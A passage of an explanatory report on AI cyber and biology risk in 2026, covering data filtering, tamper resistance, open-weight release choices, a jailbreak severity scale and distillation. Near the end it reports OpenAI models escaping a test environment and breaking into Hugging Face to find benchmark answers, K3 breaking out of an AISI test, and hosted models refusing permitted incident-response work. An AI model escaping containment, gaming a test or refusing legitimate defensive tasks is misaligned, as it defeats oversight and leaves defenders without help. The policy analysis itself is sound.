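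The filter has two stages. The first flags any text that contains at least two technical terms from a list that another AI model drew up from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 91 per cent of the pretraining documents pass this stage, which uses almost no computing. A small classifier can then read the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The strictest version skips the second stage and deletes everything flagged, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. The whole process used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

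To measure the effect of filtering, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to dangerous knowledge but not itself dangerous. A model that always chose the longest of the four answers would score 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. So they removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model couldn't compare the answers. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

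The researchers then tried to teach the missing subject back to the models. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, because the filtered models had never learned it.

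Ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $150 to rent, and O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training material. The relatively harmless test set cost over $200,000 to build, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

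Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. The filtered models answered questions about a biology paper well when they were given its abstract. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find such a paper could read it without a model. But a strong model is useful largely because it can explain and apply what it reads, so this weakness of filtering may grow as models improve. K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment.

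Filtering also doesn't work for everything. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can remove knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They also found that adding false biology to the training data often improved the models' scores on the test.

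Anthropic researchers have also tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that this cut above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33 per cent, leaving about two-thirds of it, and preserved useful abilities.

Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data probably works less well for computer security than for biology. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open models, hypothesizes in its essay *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that much dangerous biology rests on specific laboratory findings, which a model learns from particular documents and would struggle to work out for itself. But a programmer who understands a flaw well enough to repair it already knows a good deal about how to exploit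 it, and the same is likely to be true of a model.

Another difficulty is that a well-funded outsider could try to add hacking skill to a downloaded model, even if the original developer left it out. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, and post-training alone raised the score on ExploitBench, a test of exploit development, from 24.4 to 54.4. Z.ai calls the gain "emergent" and says the skill grew faster than it expected, but Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. The gain is therefore better evidence that a developer can add hacking skill late in development than that the skill appears unprompted.

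*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, which trains a model so that each category of sensitive knowledge collects in its own module that the developer can switch on or off. One model trained this way behaved approximately like several models, each trained with a different category filtered out. A developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model to vetted laboratories on its own servers. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not used the method in any Claude model, and warns that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

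### Training a model to resist tampering

The other main countermeasure is to make dangerous knowledge hard to recover after the model has learned it. One method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects while leaving harmless ones alone. In other methods, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model until they stop working. The aim is to make recovering the knowledge nearly as much work as training a new model.

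No method has come near this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best such methods withstand several hundred steps of hostile training. One well-known technique, TAR, is delicate and takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because earlier tests found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks.

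*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that TAR and a similar defence are still vulnerable to simple variations of known attacks. In its tests on a small Llama model, TAR combined with a second defence held up better than the others.

In *Deep Ignorance*, models protected by circuit breaking had trouble using harmful information even when the researchers supplied it, a case that filtering doesn't cover. Models with both defences did best overall. But training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to undo circuit breaking, so a hospital adapting a model for harmless purposes might remove it by accident. No combination of defences held up when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the information.

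O'Brien and colleagues think that changes made after pretraining rarely alter the model's underlying knowledge, which would explain why these defences fail much sooner than filtering. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which proposes a tiered approach to open release, still urges developers to invest in them, though it calls them early-stage. For now, a developer would be reckless to release the weights of a model if its refusals are all that make it safe.

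### Testing the worst case first

If refusals will not last, it makes sense to test the model without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the model for biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with other open and closed models to estimate how much risk a release would add. According to *Open Technical Problems*, gpt-oss was the only frontier open model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

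Thinking Machines has since run a similar test on Inkling and Inkling-Small, the open models it released in summer 2026. It made versions that comply with harmful requests and tested their weapons knowledge and hacking ability. These versions were comparable to existing open models. Four outside organisations also examined the original models, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk. The test was narrower than OpenAI's because it measured what Inkling can do when it stops refusing, but not what a determined group could teach it.

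Comparing a model with those already available makes sense for a single release, because withholding it protects nobody if an equally dangerous model is easy to get. But small increases in danger add up when every developer uses this comparison. If each new release is 5 per cent better at some dangerous task than the best open model before it, the tenth will be about 63 per cent better than the original, although no single step looked alarming. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as the latest step. They also want a lower danger threshold for open models than for hosted ones, since a hosted model's filters and vetting can reduce some of the risk.

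### What developers chose in 2026

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August, it gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the weights followed after two weeks of safety evaluation, and contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks is much shorter than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had hoped to give its Glasswing partners before other companies had comparable models, and Anthropic still found that repairs lagged behind discoveries. The delay let Z.ai learn more about its model, but most hospitals and water utilities could not have fixed much in that time.

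Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent restricted the cybersecurity training of Hy4, released on 4 November, to defensive work such as finding and fixing flaws. The company excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and penetration testing. Its own specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software. Tencent promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety tests.

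Hy4's limits resemble the ones Anthropic puts on Fable, where users can ask for repairs but not exploits. The engineer might get a good repair from Hy4 and a poor proof of concept. Anthropic can lift Fable's filter for a vetted tester because the ability is still in the weights. Tencent can't do the same for Hy4 if the ability is missing, so an honest penetration tester loses as much as a criminal does. Hy4 also keeps the ability to find flaws, which attackers value too. Tencent reported on the model as it built it, but what Hy4 can do after someone else has trained it on the excluded material matters more.

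Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, according to a Bloomberg report by Ding and Anderson. Moonshot could not do the same for K3, whose weights it had published in July, so anyone who prefers the older model can keep using it. K3 had broken out of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, and the researchers said this showed that it lacked cybersecurity controls.

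Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, so users can't download or customise the full version. This was a notable change for a series that is among the most downloaded open model families in the world. Alibaba could still publish the weights later. For now, companies and researchers who built their work on earlier Qwen releases have to use a hosted service or stay with an older model.

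Ding and Anderson link these decisions to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Commercial motives could also explain Alibaba's choice, because a company earns more from a strong model when customers can use it only through the company's own service. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing offensive material from training strikes "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but can't eliminate the risk.

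### What users gain from holding a copy

For many users, the main benefit of released weights is privacy. A hospital that runs a model in its own building can give it patient records without negotiating over data retention. Running the model on rented cloud machines gives the hospital much of the same control over its data, but someone else owns the computers.

Holding a copy of a model also protects users if the supplier changes or withdraws it. Solaiman and colleagues point out that local hosting guarantees access to the same version of a model for as long as the user wants it. Fable 5's customers had no such guarantee when Anthropic suspended the model in June. A company that has tested its software with one version of an open model can keep that version for years because the release cannot be reversed, which is also what alarms safety researchers.

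Releasing the weights also lets outsiders do research that needs direct access to them and to the model's internal activity, which an API doesn't provide. Thinking Machines notes that researchers had to study open weights to learn how shallow trained refusals are. Such research also benefits developers of closed models.

The argument about competition is more political. Nvidia led an industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), which compares open models to the open-source software that underlies most of the internet. Google and OpenAI signed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign. Nvidia sells the chips that people need to run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones, so neither is neutral.

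Amodei explained his reasons in a statement on Anthropic's website. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and denied that the company had ever sought to ban them. He proposed mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

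That argument is strong for biology but weaker for software, where a defender with the same model can sometimes repair a flaw the day it is found. Filtering appears to work best on specialised biological knowledge, which few users of a general model need, so developers have good reason to leave it out of any powerful open release. Filtering out computer security knowledge may not work, and it would withhold something many defenders want.

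### Between hosting and release

Developers have options between keeping a model closed and releasing its weights immediately. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. They would publish the weights of models in the green zone and suspend the release of those in the red zone. For the yellow zone in between, they suggest a staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting through an API while the developer studies the risk.

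Releasing a model in stages lets a developer see how people misuse it while the developer can still respond. This works only if the developer is willing to stop before publishing the weights. Thinking Machines says its stages don't lead automatically to publication, but it hasn't yet said what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. A developer that announces a release date in advance will find the date awkward to miss because customers and investors are waiting.

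Hosted fine-tuning gives users much of what they want from open weights. With Thinking Machines' Tinker service, customers train a model on their own data while the company keeps the weights on its machines, so it can watch for abuse and revoke access. The risk is higher than with an ordinary API because customers can change the model's behaviour. Hosted fine-tuning doesn't help a hospital that wants its records to stay in the building, or anyone who worries about the company shutting down.

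Developers can also publish a smaller model and offer the strongest one only as a hosted service. This serves people who need privacy for routine work and can't afford eight data-centre chips. A small model isn't necessarily safe, though. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported in July that Thinking Machines held back the weights of Inkling-Small, the lighter of its two models, until it had finished testing it.

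After a release, controls on an open model depend mainly on the companies that host it. Tse and colleagues want these companies to check who their customers are and monitor use. This could matter a great deal for a model as large as K3, because most people will never run it themselves. But the developer can't make every host take these steps. Featherless, for example, advertises that it logs neither prompts nor completions, which will appeal to law firms with confidential files and also to people planning fraud.

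## Estimating what a limit costs an attacker

An attacker who can't get help from one model may find it elsewhere, so a limit protects people only if the alternatives are worse for the attacker. To estimate how much worse, an analyst first names the attacker and the task, since a filter that stops a teenager may barely delay an intelligence agency. She then lists the substitutes and compares how well each would do the task. Finally, she estimates the best substitute's price, how long the attacker must wait for it, and how likely the attacker is to get caught using it. The limit's value is the difference between the attacker's prospects with the restricted model's help and with the best substitute.

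Capability gain, or uplift, refers only to what a user can do with a model beyond what other available tools already allow.

### Listing the substitutes

Suppose a criminal wants to exploit the React flaw our engineer was testing. He could try another company's hosted model, download an open one, look for a ready-made exploit, pay a programmer, or buy a stolen or resold account on the model that refused him. Anthropic's June comparison showed that weak models can exploit some published flaws, so a filter on Fable 5 probably adds very little to the time or money he needs.

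An attacker blocked from one model has fewer substitutes for harder tasks. UK AISI and CAISI, in their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gave models 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. The strongest models, tested with their outer safeguards off, turned an average of 20 flaws into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose. K3, then about to become the strongest downloadable model, did this for none. So in July, a filter that held on the strongest models kept this ability from an attacker who otherwise had only K3.

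That estimate was out of date within weeks. K3 scored 32 per cent on the whole ExploitBench test, which also gives credit for partial progress. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent in August. Z.ai reported that figure itself, but its score for GLM-5.2 matches the one the two governments measured, so the results are probably comparable.

A limit also can't hinder an attacker more than switching to a good substitute would. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, includes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each. For that task, an attacker blocked from using Fable would have to spend about $1,000 and set up GLM-5.3. That would deter a bored student, but not a gang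 that expects to earn far more.

### When more attempts make up for a weaker model

Open models are often cheaper as well as weaker. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the cost of running a long simulated attack. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

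Suppose a ransomware gang makes one such run against each company it attacks and, if nobody stops it, breaks into 10% of them with Opus but only 6% with DeepSeek. These success rates are invented. To get ten victims, the gang would have to attack 100 companies with Opus, at a computing cost of $8,500, or about 167 with DeepSeek, at a cost of about $200. If the gang doesn't care which companies it breaks into, keeping it off Opus makes it attack two-thirds more companies but lowers its computing bill.

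If the gang instead wants one particular bank, its chance of success drops from 10 per cent to 6, and repeating the attack helps less, because the same obstacle is likely to stop the model each time and the bank may notice. More attempts don't help at all when the substitute model can't do the task, as K3 apparently couldn't with the Chrome flaws. Limits should therefore hinder attackers most when they need a rare skill or have one well-defended target. The same reasoning suggests limits are more useful in biology, where each failed attempt may take weeks in a laboratory.

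An attacker who uses an open model is usually less likely to be caught, because no provider can log the requests or tell the police. But the victims' alarms work equally well whether the model is open or hosted by a provider.

### Anthropic's severity scale for jailbreaks

When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer needs a similar estimate to decide how urgently to respond. After Fable 5 returned from its June suspension, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with its Glasswing partners. Anthropic wanted developers and governments to have common terms for discussing a jailbreak's danger. The scale scores each jailbreak on four axes.

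| Axis | What it measures | What lowers or raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero if it adds nothing; highest if it gives expert-level results, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | Zero if it works on a single flaw |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Higher if the model does more of the work |
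| Discoverability | How easily a criminal could get the technique | Zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public |

The scores add up to a level from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Anthropic may not lower the level the scores give, but may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak has exposed a serious new flaw in widely used software.

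Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. A jailbreak that got a model to find this flaw in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is zero.

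A rating therefore needs a date, and it can also go up. If a researcher keeps a technique secret and someone else later posts it online, its discoverability score goes from zero to the maximum.

The draft scale has no axis for the risk of getting caught, although blocked attempts leave a record. Ease of weaponization captures this risk only in part. The scale also gives its highest capability gain scores to jailbreaks that help experts, so one that makes thousands of novices into mediocre hackers could do a lot of damage without scoring high on that axis.

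Because the baseline moves, developers also benefit from their rivals' progress, since any jailbreak looks less serious once another company's model can do the same thing without one. Dangers can add up unnoticed this way, as they can when developers compare each open release only with the models already available.

### How long a head start lasts

When a developer restricts a strong model to defenders, the defenders have time to find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers get a comparable model. AISI calls this time a window for preparation. The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of its length. Testers usually estimate the lag by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases.

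CAISI, for example, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's cybersecurity index to estimate how far the newer GLM-5.3 lags. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports another estimate, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* summarises one from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox.

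| Tester | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI, reported by Digital Watch, tested in April 2026 | General ability, DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware, September 2026 | Length of tasks a model can complete | 4.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
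| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates vary because the testers used different models and tasks. Even within AISI's study, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short exercises but almost seven on a 32-step simulated attack. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months during 2025, so the gap seemed to be closing, but the October estimate doesn't continue that trend.

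The gap in ability that a lag creates depends on how fast frontier models improve. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026), AISI estimated in February that the length of the cybersecurity tasks these models could complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would take. At that rate, a model 6.5 months behind can handle tasks about 38 per cent as long. If the best closed model could reliably do five hours of an expert's work, the best open one could do about two. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend, so the difference was probably larger this spring.

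Attackers who insist on privacy face a longer lag, because few can run a model as large as K3 themselves. In Mozilla's report, the best open model that fitted on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below the top score on a general index, while the best open model of any size scored three points below it.

Defenders also spend much of their head start on repairs. Suppose attackers are six months behind. A software company uses a restricted model to find a flaw in its product in the first month and ships the repair in the third. A hospital that installs the repair in the fifth month is one month ahead of the attackers, and one that updates its systems once a year may have no head start.

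### Anthropic's forecast about Mythos

Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos in 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, a period that has just begun.

Z.ai may have caught up early, at least in building exploits. According to a joint report on Chinese open models by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American developer tested the newest open model from Z.ai (which the report calls Zhipu, its older name) in September. The developer found that it could build complete exploits on its own at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.

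That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The rating came from a competitor of Z.ai and covered only exploit building, and on Barry's wider index GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind. If that gap is counted back from the model's release in August, it reaches January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. If it is counted back from October, when Barry published, it reaches March or April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. The wider index therefore doesn't settle whether GLM-5.3 has reached Mythos Preview.

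One company also doesn't count as "many". OpenAI has comparable models but restricts them. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, written this December, still forecasts that China will produce a model equal to Mythos "within months". Anthropic's range looks about right for the full set of skills but too long for exploit building, the skill that worried people most.

### What attackers actually use

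Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites Anthropic's autumn 2025 report of the first large espionage campaign carried out almost entirely by AI. The attackers used Claude, a closed model hosted by a provider that could monitor them.

The best-documented AI hacking campaign of 2026 ran mostly on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. In October, the security company CrowdStrike reported that Vapor Panda, a hacking group it links to China, had used ARTEX, a free program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that in 11 days a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries. It also used a second commercial model, which CrowdStrike couldn't identify. A human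 chose the targets and gave instructions at decision points, and the techniques were familiar.

CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did at nine organisations after breaking in. It told reporters that about 140 organisations had been compromised, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike: Vapor Panda used ARTEX AI on 140 targets* (2026), but that figure includes cases in which it had only moderate confidence.

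Price may explain part of the choice of model. The planning agents in one intrusion read about 1.4 billion tokens. If that intrusion had the same mix of tokens as AISI's test runs, it would have cost about $17 on DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,190 on Opus. A spy agency could easily afford either, but across 200 targets the difference would be more than $200,000.

Other attackers have made similar choices. The House committees' report describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese penetration testing tool with a DeepSeek model. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably one person in China and not a state group, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Google's threat analysts have seen several groups use ARTEX since late August,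 including criminals who extort money, but have not yet seen evidence of hacking without any human involvement.

These reports leave out a lot. An AI company sees only what people do with its own models, so reports from Anthropic and OpenAI will mostly describe misuse of Claude and GPT. A security company sees the victim's side and often can't tell which model sent the commands. CrowdStrike had recovered transcripts from Vapor Panda and still couldn't name the second model. Knowing that an attacker used ARTEX doesn't identify the model either, because ARTEX can work with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and many others. Someone who runs an open model on his own computer leaves no log with a provider, and careful attackers appear in fewer reports than careless ones.

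Analysts can't observe what the attackers would have done without the limits. The known ARTEX campaigns mostly involve people in or linked to China, who might have chosen DeepSeek anyway because it was familiar and cheap. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in most of October, but some of that rise may come from analysts learning what to look for.

### Distillation

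Developers can also copy a hosted model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that a developer can target particular skills by choosing the prompts. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls it adversarial distillation when they distil someone else's model without permission. How well this works depends partly on how many answers they can collect and how much computing power they have for training.

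Training a new model on a hosted model's answers gets around the hosted model's limits because the individual requests can be harmless. A company might collect a million good answers to programming questions, all of which a safety classifier should allow. The new model learns programming skills that also help with hacking, and if its developer publishes the weights, attackers get a better substitute for the hosted model.

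Providers mostly fight distillation by looking for suspicious accounts. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (Wildeford, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). That averages about 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might send, so each account could look innocent by itself. OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*).

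The most valuable material to someone copying a model is its hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. Providers usually show users only a summary. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that in July over 4,000 users sent OpenAI's models 16,000 requests designed to extract this reasoning. OpenAI stopped the campaign by 28 July and said the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. That month, Moonshot denied making its K3 model by distillation.

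OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the current request's reasoning, their success rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. At the earlier-request rates, 16,000 attempts would yield about 8,600 pieces of reasoning from the older model and 32 from the newer one. A real campaign might succeed more or less often than OpenAI's automated attackers.

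It is less clear how much hiding the reasoning slows down someone copying a model. OpenAI trained two copies of the same student model on a stronger model's work in coding and defensive security. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what users normally see, including summaries. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and the other copy did better with less. OpenAI still concludes that protecting the reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking ability. Its study also suggests that a student learns a good deal from ordinary answers, which a company that sells them can't hide.

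On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The agencies named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (September 2026). Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026) reported that in July talks, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

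The Chinese reply is right that distillation is a normal technique, but that doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. If distillation contributes a great deal to Chinese models, better defences against it should make them lag further behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the lag could reach nine months, but new American limits on chips are taking effect at the same time, so a longer lag wouldn't prove that the defences worked.

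### Do limits mostly hurt defenders?

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that closed models with the strongest hacking skills should be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He reasons that attackers already have open models only a few months behind the closed ones, and can remove the safeguards and train them further for hacking. They are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, where dedicated teams watch for abuse. He also argues that skilled, well-funded teams can already break into any organisation they want, and that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before they release it.

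The evidence since July supports the first part of this. Vapor Panda chose DeepSeek, as Saxe's argument would predict, and a November test by Vals suggests that this choice needn't put an attacker at much of a disadvantage. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, DeepSeek completed 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated network attacks, against 81 per cent for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which is limited to trusted partners. Each attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the less restricted GPT-6 Sol. For routine intrusions like these, keeping an attacker off OpenAI's best model achieves little.

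Saxe's claim that attackers avoid closed models is weaker. The 2025 espionage campaign used a closed model, and Vapor Panda's unidentified second model may also have been closed. Attackers who do avoid closed models may do so partly because of the limits that Saxe wants to relax. Saxe also wrote that there had been no crisis or sudden jump in attacks. That needs qualifying after a campaign that reached 200 organisations in 11 days, although Google's Rohit Nambiar described the campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers.

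The argument for delay is strongest where the substitutes fail completely. In July no open model was known to write full exploits for the Chrome flaws, and by then Glasswing partners had spent three months searching their own code with Mythos. They found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. If criminals had got Mythos on the same day, both sides would have been racing to find those flaws. But attackers could still use GLM-5.3 to find flaws that partners have found and not yet fixed.

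Delay also helps people who can't react quickly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, as saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't. Saxe's point about defenders checking their code before release applies much more to a software company than to the hospital that buys its software.

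Defenders can also switch to other models, so limits harm them less. Aspen Digital reports that in outside evaluations, GLM-5.2 performed well compared with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at investigating attacks and finding flaws, at half the cost. If Anthropic refuses a defender access, she can use GLM-5.2 instead, provided her employer allows Chinese models.

Limits on closed models therefore make sense only for the few tasks that open models can't yet do. Saxe is mostly right about published flaws and ordinary intrusions. Limits could become useful for more tasks if open models stop improving at hacking. Saxe thinks stopping the spread of these skills would take a degree of cooperation between the United States and China that has failed on other issues. But Tencent and Moonshot have already weakened the hacking skills of their newest models, and Ding and Anderson report that China's draft export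 ban might also restrict the overseas use of "world-leading" language models. GLM-5.3 will stay available whatever Beijing decides, and attackers can keep training it.

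## Keeping AI tools usable for defenders

If one model refuses a defender's request, she can switch to another, but that takes time she may not have during an attack. Two companies ran into refusals during incidents in 2026, Hugging Face in July and OpenCode in October.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the weekend of 11 July 2026, an intruder broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face through a malicious dataset that ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack in thousands of small steps. The company detected the attack through its own monitoring, in which a language model sorts security alerts. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but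 the company found no sign of tampering with its public models.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done. The log held more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys. The company wanted AI agents to read all of it, rebuild the timeline and list every credential the intruder had touched.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log of a hack with hosted models. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". The team switched to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. It finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside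 the company.

Anthropic intends its classifiers to allow log analysis and incident response, so if a classifier blocked these requests, those were false positives by the company's definition. Falling back from Fable to Opus would not have helped much, since Opus also refused.

On 21 July OpenAI announced that the intruder was a group of its own models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the company had been testing their hacking ability on a benchmark called ExploitGym, with their safeguards reduced. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype, got out of the test environment through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. They don't seem to have been trying to do damage. A Hugging Face investigator said that the models sent every destructive command to the company's cloud systems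 in a mode that only simulates the result.

Hugging Face had caught and analysed the intrusion before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) explains that OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so, and only then realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs of its models breaking out of test environments.

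The safeguards on hosted models therefore hindered the victim but not the attacker, which was running inside OpenAI with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face wrote that this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, called closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). He has an interest in saying so because his company's business depends on open models. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, argued that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle easily. He is right about reading a log, but his argument doesn't apply to something like the Chrome exploits, which no open model was known to write in July.

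### OpenCode's 48 hours

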